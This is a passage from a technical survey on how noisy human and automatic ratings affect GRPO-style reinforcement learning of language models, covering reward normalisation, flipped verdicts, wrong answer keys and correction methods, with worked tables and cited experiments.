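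| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the rating | +20 | −14 | +14 | −20 |
| Close group, true value | 49 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| Close group, rating | 69 | 36 | 64 | 31 |
| Close group, advantage | +1.14 | −0.84 | +0.84 | −1.14 |
| Wide group, true value | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Wide group, rating | 40 | 26 | 74 | 60 |
| Wide group, advantage | −0.54 | −1.31 | +1.31 | +0.54 |

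In the wide group, the two better answers still get positive advantages, but in the close group the worst answer gets the largest advantage and the best gets the smallest. These errors are unlucky, but over many sets of ratings the worst answer would outscore the best 47 per cent of the time in the close group and 2 per cent of the time in the wide group.

Noise adds 300 on average to the variance of four ratings. This is three quarters of a single rating's noise variance of 400, because subtracting the group mean removes the other quarter. The true values add 0.5 in the close group and 500 in the wide one, so noise makes up 99.8 per cent of the variance in the close group and 37.5 per cent in the wide group. Rescaling still gives both groups the same total weight.

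Redrawn noise does not change the average update of a plain policy gradient, but it does after division, because the noise also affects the divisor. In the close group, bell-curve errors lower the best answer's average advantage from +1.41 to +0.05, although single advantages are still typically about 1 in size. In the wide group, noise lowers the best answer's average advantage from +1.34 to +1.09.

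Extra raters help the close group very little. Averaging four ratings of each answer cuts the noise variance from 300 to 75, but noise still makes up 99 per cent of the spread, and the division scales it back up. Each answer would need about 600 ratings before true differences contributed as much to the spread as noise does.

If a developer only subtracts the mean, the errors in both groups keep their original size. Dividing gives errors in the close group about 1.6 times the weight of errors in the wide group. The factor is this small because the noise also increases the close group's divisor. If the raters were more consistent, with errors that had a standard deviation of 2 points, the factor would be about 12.

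### The variance bound in RAGEN-2

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, derive a lower limit on how much a normalised update must vary. For one prompt with K sampled answers,

variance of the gradient estimate ≥ (1/K) × (σ² / RV) × average of |u|²

Here σ² is the noise variance, u is the score vector and RV is the variance of the observed rewards for that prompt. The proof divides by the true standard deviation of these rewards instead of an estimate from the group. Wang and colleagues conclude that prompts with low reward variance get disproportionately noisy updates.

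RV includes the noise, unlike the signal spread, so σ²/RV is the share of the spread that is noise and cannot exceed 1. This share is 0.999 for the close group and 0.44 for the wide one. The limit therefore rises as true differences shrink but levels off once noise accounts for the whole spread.

The experiments mostly tested whether leaving out prompts with low reward variance helps. Wang and colleagues trained language models on tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. They ranked the prompts in each batch by observed reward variance and kept the highest-ranked ones that together made up 90 per cent of the total variance. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised GRPO's peak success rate on Sokoban from 12.1 to 21.1 per cent. Under Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, the rate fell slightly, from 12.1 to 11.7 per cent. This fits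 the analysis, since low-variance prompts already have little influence without that division.

A further test sorted the prompts by reward variance, split them into quarters and trained a separate model on each. Success on Sokoban was 21.1 per cent for the quarter with the highest variance, then 19.5, 10.7 and 11.0 per cent as variance fell. Low-variance prompts were clearly less useful, but noise may not be the reason. If every attempt at a puzzle fails in the same way, even perfect rewards cannot show which attempt was better.

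Filtering lowered GRPO's success rate by 3 points on FrozenLake, a game of crossing ice without falling into holes. In a related set of runs, filtering helped when reward variance differed greatly between prompts. When the variance was similar across prompts, filtering did harm because it discarded prompts almost at random.

Wang and colleagues also made the moves in FrozenLake increasingly random. Filtering had a clear advantage when up to half the moves were random, but no advantage when 80 to 100 per cent were. At those levels, chance produced large reward differences for every prompt, so high variance no longer showed which prompts were useful. Noise in human ratings causes the same problem. In the worked example, the observed variances are 279 and 338, although the variances of the true values are 0.5 and 500.

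### Subtracting the mean without dividing

The direct alternative is to keep the subtraction and drop the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* tested this on open-ended requests by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot users. The model wrote eight answers per prompt, and a reward model scored their quality. The reward was either this score alone or the score multiplied by a bonus for answers that differed from the rest of the group in wording or in meaning. The table shows results with division, then without.

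| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard creative writing win rate | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 48.7 → 52.6 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.1 → 2.3 |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5 → 53.8 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.8 → 3.6 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6 → 55.2 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.4 → 5.5 |

Dropping the division improved eight of these nine results, and the one decline, of 0.9 points, was well within the margin of error. On mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference. This is consistent with the noise explanation, since those rewards contain no noise for the division to enlarge.

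However, the ablation did not measure or vary the noise. The reward model's errors were fixed, and new human ratings might behave differently. Dropping the division also changes the size of the rewards relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which could account for some of the improvement.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, also left out the division by the group's standard deviation. Their rewards ran from 0 to 1 and combined an AI judge's scores with automatic checks of requirements such as length. They point out that, after division, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 give the same advantages as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Instead, they multiplied each deviation from the group mean by 6, which is the same as dividing by about 0.17 in every group. A group with a standard deviation of 0.04 then gets advantages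 of about 0.25 in size instead of 1.

On a 7-billion-parameter model, training with and without the division performed similarly at first, but training without it then improved faster and reached a higher peak. Each method had only a single diagnostic run, and the validation test measured how well the model followed checkable instructions, not the quality of its writing.

Weng and colleagues also measured how much their judge's inconsistency affected the advantages. They had it score the same 16 answers to each of 100 prompts ten times. The sign of an answer's advantage flipped 18.6 per cent of the time, so training would have encouraged an answer after one scoring and discouraged it after another. Adding the automatic checks, which always return the same result, reduced this to 11.8 per cent. Leaving out the division would not prevent these flips, since dividing by a positive number never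 changes a sign, but it would keep the flipped advantages small when the answers' scores are close.

Dividing rewards by their spread within the group can also help when raters use more of the scale for some tasks than for others. Suppose raters score poems only between 45 and 55 but use the whole scale for translations, and their errors on poems are proportionally smaller. Without division, the model would learn almost entirely from the translations, though the ratings of poems are just as informative.

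Some results on other tasks also favour division. Wang and colleagues found that GRPO reached a success rate of 70.9 per cent on FrozenLake and Dr. GRPO reached 23.2 per cent, while the two were within a point of each other on the other three tasks. Dr. GRPO also handles answer length differently, so the division may not explain the whole gap. However, a program computes the rewards in these tasks, and on open-ended tasks the published comparisons mostly favour subtracting the mean without dividing.

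### What one extreme rating does to the rest of the group

Dividing by the standard deviation also lets one bad rating affect the rewards of every other answer in the group. Suppose four answers deserve 48, 50, 52 and 50, and a rater accidentally gives the last one 100. The standard deviation becomes about 15 times larger, so the differences between the other three rescaled rewards become about 15 times smaller.

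| Answer deserves | 48 | 50 | 52 | 50 (rated 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage with correct ratings | −1.41 | 0 | +1.41 | 0 |
| Advantage with the extreme rating | −0.67 | −0.58 | −0.48 | +1.73 |

The advantage of the best answer over the worst shrinks from 2.83 to 0.18, and training now makes the best answer less likely. In *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove that as one reward in a group of G answers grows without limit, its advantage approaches √(G − 1) and every other advantage approaches −1/√(G − 1). The differences between the correctly rated answers therefore vanish. An extremely low reward has the same effect with the signs reversed.

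Subtracting the mean without dividing would preserve the 4-point difference between the best and worst answers, but the extreme rating would then enter the update with its full deviation of +37.5 points. Li, Tian and colleagues show that replacing the mean with a more robust centre does not solve the problem, because as long as all the deviations share one divisor, either the extreme answer's influence grows without limit or the other differences disappear.

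Their solution compresses each deviation d before normalising it:

compressed deviation = d / √(1 + (d/κ)²)

Small deviations barely change, and none can exceed κ. If κ is 10 points and the centre is the median, 51, the mistaken rating's deviation falls from 49 points to 9.8. After normalisation, the gap between the ratings of 48 and 52 is 0.75, about four times as large as under GRPO.

They tested this on 5,000 stored groups of 16 answers, changing one reward-model score in each. When the change was four times the standard deviation of all scores, GRPO's normalisation kept 14.5 per cent of the contrast between the other answers, and their method kept 52.9 per cent. This is an extreme test, because scores varied much less within a group than overall, so the change was about 28 times the typical spread within a group. By their formula, if an average answer's score moved by only twice the group's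 standard deviation, GRPO's normalisation would keep about 90 per cent of the contrast.

A scale from 0 to 100 also limits the damage from an extreme rating when answers differ widely. If the true values are 20, 40, 60 and 80 and a rater gives the third answer 100, the other three keep their order and the best of them still has a positive advantage. Extreme ratings therefore do the most harm when the answers are close in quality. In training on mathematics problems, the robust treatment of rewards raised average accuracy across five tests by only 1 point.

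### Adding noise on purpose

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *ReDit* that noise can speed up training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school and competition mathematics, and a related model on geometry problems with diagrams. The rewards came from fixed rules, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Before GRPO normalised the rewards within each group, they added a small random number to every reward, drawn either from a uniform distribution between −0.05 and 0.05 or from a bell curve with the same standard deviation, 0.029.

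| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) | Geometry3K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.9 | 39.0 | 40.4 |
| GRPO | 89.1 | 48.0 | 43.1 |
| GRPO with uniform noise | 90.5 | 52.0 | 44.4 |
| GRPO with bell-curve noise | 90.8 | 52.6 | 44.7 |

After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with noise had passed the level that ordinary GRPO reached after 9,000. Noise in the range ±0.01 had little effect, ±0.05 worked best, and ±0.5 seemed to hide the original reward and could lower performance.

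Wei and colleagues argue that the noise helps because the rewards are coarse. When all answers to a prompt are wrong, every reward is 0, so the advantages are also 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. A few correct answers can then cause a sudden large update. They argue that noise smooths out both extremes and encourages the model to explore. They also add the noise variance to the reward variance in Razin and colleagues' theorem on slow training.

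That use of the theorem doesn't work, because redrawn noise adds nothing to the differences between expected rewards. The theorem also sets only a minimum training time, so lowering that minimum does not make training faster.

Noise breaks ties at random. Suppose four wrong answers receive random additions of +0.03, −0.01, +0.02 and −0.04. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.10, −0.37, +0.73 and −1.46, as large as those in a group with real differences. But these advantages don't reflect which answer came closest to being right. Another draw could reverse them, and over many draws each answer's advantage averages zero. The close group behaves in nearly the same way because there are almost no true differences between its answers.

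When rewards within a group differ, this noise has almost no effect. If one of four answers is correct, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.43, about 15 times that of the noise, and the correct answer's advantage stays near 1.73. The noise therefore can't prevent sudden large updates by shrinking the advantages in these groups.

Some of the other experiments also fit the tie-breaking explanation poorly. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so the noise in a tied group stays tiny and should help much less than it does with GRPO. Yet on GSM8K the noise raised accuracy by 1.6 points with Dr. GRPO and by 1.7 with GRPO. It also added 1.8 points with DAPO, which discards tied groups, although those groups would have been kept if the noise was added before the check for ties. When Wei and colleagues replaced the rule-based rewards with a reward model's continuous scores, noise made no visible difference.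 This fits their explanation, because such scores rarely tie, but noise this small would also have little effect on scores that already differed.

Chance may explain part of the results. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so an accuracy near 90 per cent has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and improvements of 1.6 to 1.8 points are not much larger than differences that could arise by chance. The 4.5-point gain on MATH is harder to attribute to chance, although the accuracy of ordinary GRPO fluctuated during training.

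If the improvement is real, random movement is a more plausible cause than better information about the answers. Drift caused by tied groups may occasionally stop the model from repeating the same mistakes. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work showing that entirely random rewards could improve Qwen models, though they also report faster learning with Llama and Mistral models. Adding noise only to tied groups, and then only to the other groups, would test the explanation directly.

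The finding gives little reason to welcome disagreement between human raters. The noise that worked best had a standard deviation of 3 per cent of the gap between a right and a wrong answer. For human ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, the figure is 50 per cent even when two translations are 40 points apart. Scores on a 100-point scale also rarely tie.

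## Errors in yes-or-no ratings

Many chatbots collect only a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down from their users. A rater can form an impression of an answer and approve it if the impression passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 out of 100 and impressions of the same answer have a standard deviation of 26 points. Raters then approve an answer with an expected rating of 60 about 65 per cent of the time, and one with an expected rating of 40 about 35 per cent of the time. The same variation that moves numerical scores up and down therefore leads raters to reject some good answers and approve some bad ones.

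If a share q of raters give an answer a thumbs-up, scored as 1, and the rest score it 0, the ratings have an average of q and a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)). This is the largest standard deviation possible for ratings between 0 and 1 with that average.

The amount of information left in the ratings depends on Youden's index, J, which is the approval rate of good answers minus that of bad ones. J is therefore also the gap between their average rewards. Raters who approve 80 per cent of good answers and 40 per cent of bad ones have a J of 0.4. If half of a model's answers are good and the baseline is ideal, one error-free rating gives the right direction for a policy gradient. With a J of 0.4, it takes about 20 ratings to bring the standard error down to half the gradient. If raters approve 60 per cent of good answers and 40 per cent of bad ones, J is 0.2 and it takes about 96.

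J depends on the answers as well as the raters. The raters with a threshold of 50 have a J of 0.30 for answers that deserve 60 and 40. If the model improves until its answers deserve 90 and 70, the same raters approve 94 per cent of the better answers and 78 per cent of the worse ones. J falls to 0.16, even though the gap in quality is still 20 points, because most answers now pass the threshold.

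### How J sets the direction of learning

*Rate or Fate?* derives how these errors affect training with GRPO. In the simplest case, every answer is either good or bad, and a share p of the model's answers to a prompt are bad. The chance that a rater makes an error depends only on whether the answer is good, and errors on different answers are independent.

The overall approval rate is the chance of approving a good answer minus Jp. For the raters who approve 80 per cent of good answers and 40 per cent of bad ones, it is 0.6 when half the answers are bad, so the rewards have a standard deviation σ of 0.49. GRPO divides by σ, so the average advantage is J/σ higher for good answers than for bad ones. Here the difference is 0.82, compared with 2 for error-free ratings.

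The update lowers the log-odds of a bad answer in proportion to p(1 − p) times this difference. A small change in the log-odds in turn changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Putting the two together gives

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. In the example, the share of bad answers falls at 41 per cent of its error-free speed.

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of the average update. When J is positive, bad answers become rarer. When J is zero, the average update is zero, and the model only drifts at random because each step uses a limited sample of answers and ratings. When J is negative, raters approve bad answers more often than good ones, so training makes bad answers more common until they replace the good ones. Learning also stops if p is 1, because the model never produces a good answer to reinforce.

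### Strict and lenient raters with the same J

*Rate or Fate?* summarizes the effect of errors as a delay, with training needing roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5. Under the same assumptions, the doubling would be exact for an algorithm that subtracts the group's mean without dividing by its spread. If the algorithm does divide by the spread, the delay depends on which errors raters make as well as on J.

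Solving the equation for three kinds of raters, all with a J of 0.4, shows the difference. The table gives the number of steps for each as a multiple of the number needed with error-free ratings.

| Raters | Bad answers fall from 90% to 50% | From 50% to 10% | From 10% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: approve 80% of good and 40% of bad answers | 3.1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Lenient: approve all good and 60% of bad answers | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
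| Strict: approve 40% of good and no bad answers | 1.7 | 2.9 | 8.1 |

Strict raters are better early in training, when nearly all answers are bad. They approve very few answers, so the spread of the ratings is small, and dividing by it gives each approval a large advantage.

Lenient raters, who never reject good answers, are better late in training. Once nearly all answers are good, these raters reject very few, so the spread of ratings shrinks along with the share of bad answers. Dividing by this spread strengthens the remaining signal, and the share of bad answers then falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of training steps, as it does with error-free ratings. If raters sometimes reject good answers, the spread never disappears and the share falls only as 1/t. Cutting the remaining bad answers to a tenth requires training about three times as long with lenient raters and ten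 times as long with the others.

### The test on code generation

The experiments on this question use automatic checkers instead of people, because a program can determine the correct verdict before researchers introduce errors. *Rate or Fate?* trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems, with eight answers per problem and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. It used unit tests to get the true verdict on each program, then flipped verdicts at random to produce the chosen error rates. After two passes over the training problems, the model was tested on 594 other problems. The table shows the share it solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs.

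| J | Bad answers approved | Good answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Before training | | | 12.8% |

The direction of learning changed where the equation predicts. At a J of −0.1, however, the model lost nearly all its ability, whereas the equation predicts a slow decline. The paper suggests that answers may have grown too long and been cut off. The software gives cut-off answers a reward of zero, which would have lowered J further.

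The early stage of training is a better explanation for the difference between 16.0 and 14.6 per cent, since about 87 per cent of the model's answers were bad at the start. With that share of bad answers, the equation gives the strict checker 52 per cent of the error-free speed and the lenient one 23 per cent. Their actual gains were 40 and 22 per cent of the error-free gain. The paper also takes the difference as support for its late-stage law, but that law predicts better results with checkers that never reject a good answer, and the run with such a checker did worse.

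The agreement is only partial, because the equation also gives the checker with a J of 0.7 about 52 per cent of the error-free speed, whereas its gain was 72 per cent. One likely reason is that the equation does not account for group size. The strict checker approved fewer than 4 per cent of the first answers, so most groups of eight would have contained no approvals, and the model would have learned nothing from them.

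### Does noise only slow learning down?

According to the equation, training reaches the same end point for any positive J if it runs long enough. The code experiments could not confirm this because they stopped after 1,410 steps.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported an unusually high tolerance for errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, with four answers per problem, and reversed the rewards for randomly chosen problems. Accuracy on the standard MATH-500 test started at 5 per cent and peaked at 75.9 per cent with correct rewards and at 72.0 per cent with rewards reversed for 40 per cent of problems (a J of 0.2). Training failed when rewards were reversed for half the problems.

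Another experiment by Lv and colleagues makes this result less impressive. They rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking its answers, and accuracy still peaked at 70.2 per cent before declining. Most of the improvement therefore required no information about which answers were right. Correct rewards added 5.6 points to that peak, and the heavily corrupted ones 1.8.

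Other models are less tolerant. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when rewards were reversed for 30 per cent of problems, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning, which limited its performance even with correct rewards.

### Flipping one answer or the whole group

For each problem they selected, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards of all its answers together. They argued that reversing the rewards of answers separately would only slow training and hardly affect the final result, but they did not report testing this.

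Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared the two in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained two models on 374 short Python problems, with 16 answers per problem and three unit tests per answer. An answer's reward was the share of tests it passed, so flipping an answer turned a reward of 1 into 0, or a reward of one third into two thirds. They redrew the flips every time a problem came up. The table shows each model's best score on 90 other problems, as a percentage of tests passed.

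| What was flipped, at a rate of 10% | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| All answers to a problem together | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| Each answer separately | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| Each test result separately | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Flipping answers separately lowered scores by almost 4 points, compared with less than 1 point for flipping whole groups. The results for separate flips come from only one or two runs per model, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

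Flipping every rating in a group reverses the sign of each advantage without changing its size. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is 1 − 2f times the correct one, or 80 per cent of it at a flip rate of 10 per cent. Flipping ratings separately shrinks the average signal by a similar amount, but it also creates differences within groups whose correct ratings are all the same.

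Suppose all 16 answers to a problem are correct. Flipping the whole group gives every answer a reward of 0, so every advantage is still zero. If the checker mistakenly rejects only one answer, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 get +0.26. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being flipped, 81 per cent of such groups contain at least one error. These false signals average out over time, but they add noise to the updates, and the noise grows as the model masters more problems.

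Plesner and colleagues found little loss from whole-group flips at rates up to 20 per cent. Averaged over two fixed points late in training, Qwen3 8B scored within 1 point of its score without flips, although the confidence intervals allow for losses of 3 or 4 points. Its best score was 88.0 at a flip rate of 30 per cent, 81.7 at 40 per cent and 59.9 at 50 per cent. The model improved on its starting score of 48.7 even at 50 per cent, where J was zero. The flips did not affect a fixed penalty for answers without a block of code, so the model could still learn to use the right format.

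Human errors usually resemble separate flips more than whole-group flips, because when different users judge different answers, one person's mistaken thumbs-down does not reverse anyone else's verdict. Training's tolerance of reversed ratings on 40 per cent of problems is therefore a poor guide to how many mistaken approvals it can withstand.

### Why the end point can fall

Developers train for a limited number of steps, so a delay lowers the model's quality if training ends before it catches up. More training can in principle recover the lost quality, but it may not recover a loss caused by a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

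With such a penalty, training settles where the pull of the rewards balances the pull back towards the starting model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* uses an idealised form of GRPO in which this balance is

log-odds of a good answer = log-odds in the starting model + J/(βσ)

where β is the strength of the penalty and σ is the spread of the observed rewards at that point. Errors reduce J and change σ, and the paper proves that the end point is always lower than with correct rewards.

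The size of the loss depends heavily on β. Suppose half of the starting model's answers are good and the raters approve 80 per cent of good answers and 40 per cent of bad ones. With a β of 1, the share of good answers settles at about 70 per cent, compared with nearly 100 per cent for error-free ratings. With a β of 0.1, the share exceeds 99.9 per cent with either set of ratings.

In experiments with a penalty and a fixed budget, *Noise-corrected GRPO* found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the error rates. Gupta and Joshi point out that this set-up also left out clipping, a standard limit on update size. Restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points, so reward errors may not explain the whole loss.

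### Wrong answer keys

When flips are random, the right answer to every problem still earns a higher average reward than a wrong one, as long as J is positive. A mistake in the answer key, however, is fixed noise. If the key gives 12 for a problem whose answer is 15, the checker rejects 15 and approves 12 every time the problem comes up, so repeating the problem reinforces the mistake.

The effect of a given overall error rate therefore depends on how the errors are spread across problems. If a checker reverses 30 per cent of its verdicts at random, J is 0.4 on every problem. If 30 per cent of the answer keys are wrong, J is 1 on most problems but zero or negative on the rest, and longer training cannot lead the model to the right answer on those.

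Earlier research had suggested that models could learn well even from answer keys that were all wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined a dataset from that research, whose keys were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong. In a random sample of 20 keys, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had missed a right answer written in a different notation. After checking the whole dataset with stronger language models and inspecting samples by hand, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4 per cent of the problems, leaving 12,769 with wrong keys.

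After training on these problems with wrong keys, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC (the last two are sets of competition problems) than after training with correct keys. Training on wrong keys did no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. The average drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10 per cent to 9.8 points at 100 per cent.

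These keys were especially easy for the model to match because they were its own mistakes. It received two and a half times as much reward on them as on correct keys, and its outputs became less varied. When given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. Keys that were random whole numbers did even more harm, and accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below that of the untrained model. The model would rarely have matched such a key, so J was close to zero. In that case the simple equation predicts drift, but not such a large decline.

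Zhu and Kang also studied natural human errors in BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries that answer them. They checked 600 examples and corrected 372. Five large models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

Zhu and Kang call the earlier claims of robustness invalid. The contaminated keys do undermine claims about training on entirely wrong data, but the results with random flips concern a different kind of error, and the two sets of findings are compatible.

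### Which results apply to human approval

The algebra of J applies to people as well as programs, provided their errors are random among answers of the same quality. Differences between users who each judge a few answers probably meet this condition roughly. Raters must also approve good answers more often than bad ones, and the more errors they make, the more ratings training needs.

A misunderstanding shared by all raters is more like a wrong answer key. If most users believe a myth, they will reject the correct answer whenever the model gives it, and so will new users. Systematic errors that a model can learn to trigger are still the most dangerous.

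The limits measured on mathematics problems and unit tests, which have right answers, do not apply to advice or poems, whose quality varies by degrees. Developers would have to choose a dividing line between good and bad before they could calculate J, and its value would change as the model improved.

Lv and colleagues ran a test closer to human approval, using open-ended requests. They trained reward models to different levels of accuracy on people's judgements of which of two answers was more helpful, then used these reward models to train versions of Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o compared the resulting versions on 200 requests. The version trained with an 85-per-cent-accurate reward model had a win rate only 4 percentage points above its loss rate against the version trained with a 75-per-cent-accurate one, and about 25 points above it against the version trained with a 65-per-cent-accurate one.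 The less accurate reward models also gave scores with a smaller spread, so accuracy may not explain the whole difference. The reward models' errors were also fixed, unlike those of new raters.

### Correcting for known error rates

*Noise-corrected GRPO* corrects rewards much as CleanRM corrects the labels for a reward model. Given the rates of both kinds of error, it replaces each reward of 1 or 0 with

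corrected reward = (reward − chance of approving a bad answer) / J

If raters approve 80 per cent of good answers and 40 per cent of bad ones, the corrected reward is +1.5 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. Good answers then average 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1, and bad answers average 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 0. The drawback is that the rewards for a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down now differ by 2.5 points instead of 1.

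The correction has no effect on ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread undoes any shift or rescaling. The method therefore divides by an estimate of the spread that correct rewards would have had. If half the answers are good, the corrected rewards have a variance of 1.5, of which 1.25 comes from rating errors. Subtracting that 1.25 leaves 0.25, the variance of error-free ratings. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the spread, so it doesn't need this estimate.

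The paper tested the correction on small language models, first with artificial flips and then with real reward models whose scores it converted to yes-or-no verdicts. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training with Dr. GRPO.

| Model and source of errors | Bad answers approved | Good answers rejected | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, artificial flips | 10% | 20% | 69.4 | 71.2 |
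| Qwen3-0.6B, artificial flips | 40% | 50% | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, AceMath reward model | 2% | 39% | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AceMath reward model | 2% | 39% | 52.5 | 59.2 |

Without errors, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3 per cent, so the correction recovered only part of the loss. On programming problems with a much less accurate reward model, the correction added 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for the other.

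The method used a single pair of error rates for all problems. In Dr. GRPO, the correction therefore multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1/J. It doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong or change which answers a group's rewards favour. It does strengthen the rewards relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which counteracts the noise, since noise had in effect made that penalty stronger.

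Like CleanRM, the method needs trusted labels to estimate the error rates. The paper set aside a fifth of the training problems for this, about 1,500 on GSM8K, and made half of their correct answers wrong by changing numbers. A reward model may detect these artificial mistakes more or less often than the ones a language model makes. The number of trusted labels needed for a given precision grows with 1/J², so correcting for the worst raters takes the most labels. With human raters, developers would need labels from experts and would have to collect new ones as the model's answers changed.

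Corrections of this kind fail when errors depend on the question. Zhu and Kang tested a related method that needs only the rate at which raters reject good answers. With half the answer keys wrong, it did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO, even with the true error rates. It also failed on the human errors in BIRD, where the corrected models scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on clean data. A single error rate is an average over all questions, but a model learns each answer from that question's key. If the key is wrong, scaling up the reward pushes the model harder towards the wrong answer.

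The same method has worked on a narrower kind of systematic error. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a checker rejected correct answers because of their format, and the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. The method estimated the rejection rate during training by sending about 10 per cent of the rejected answers to a second checker. Developers could similarly ask experts to review a sample of thumbs-down ratings, which would also show whether mistakes were concentrated on particular questions.
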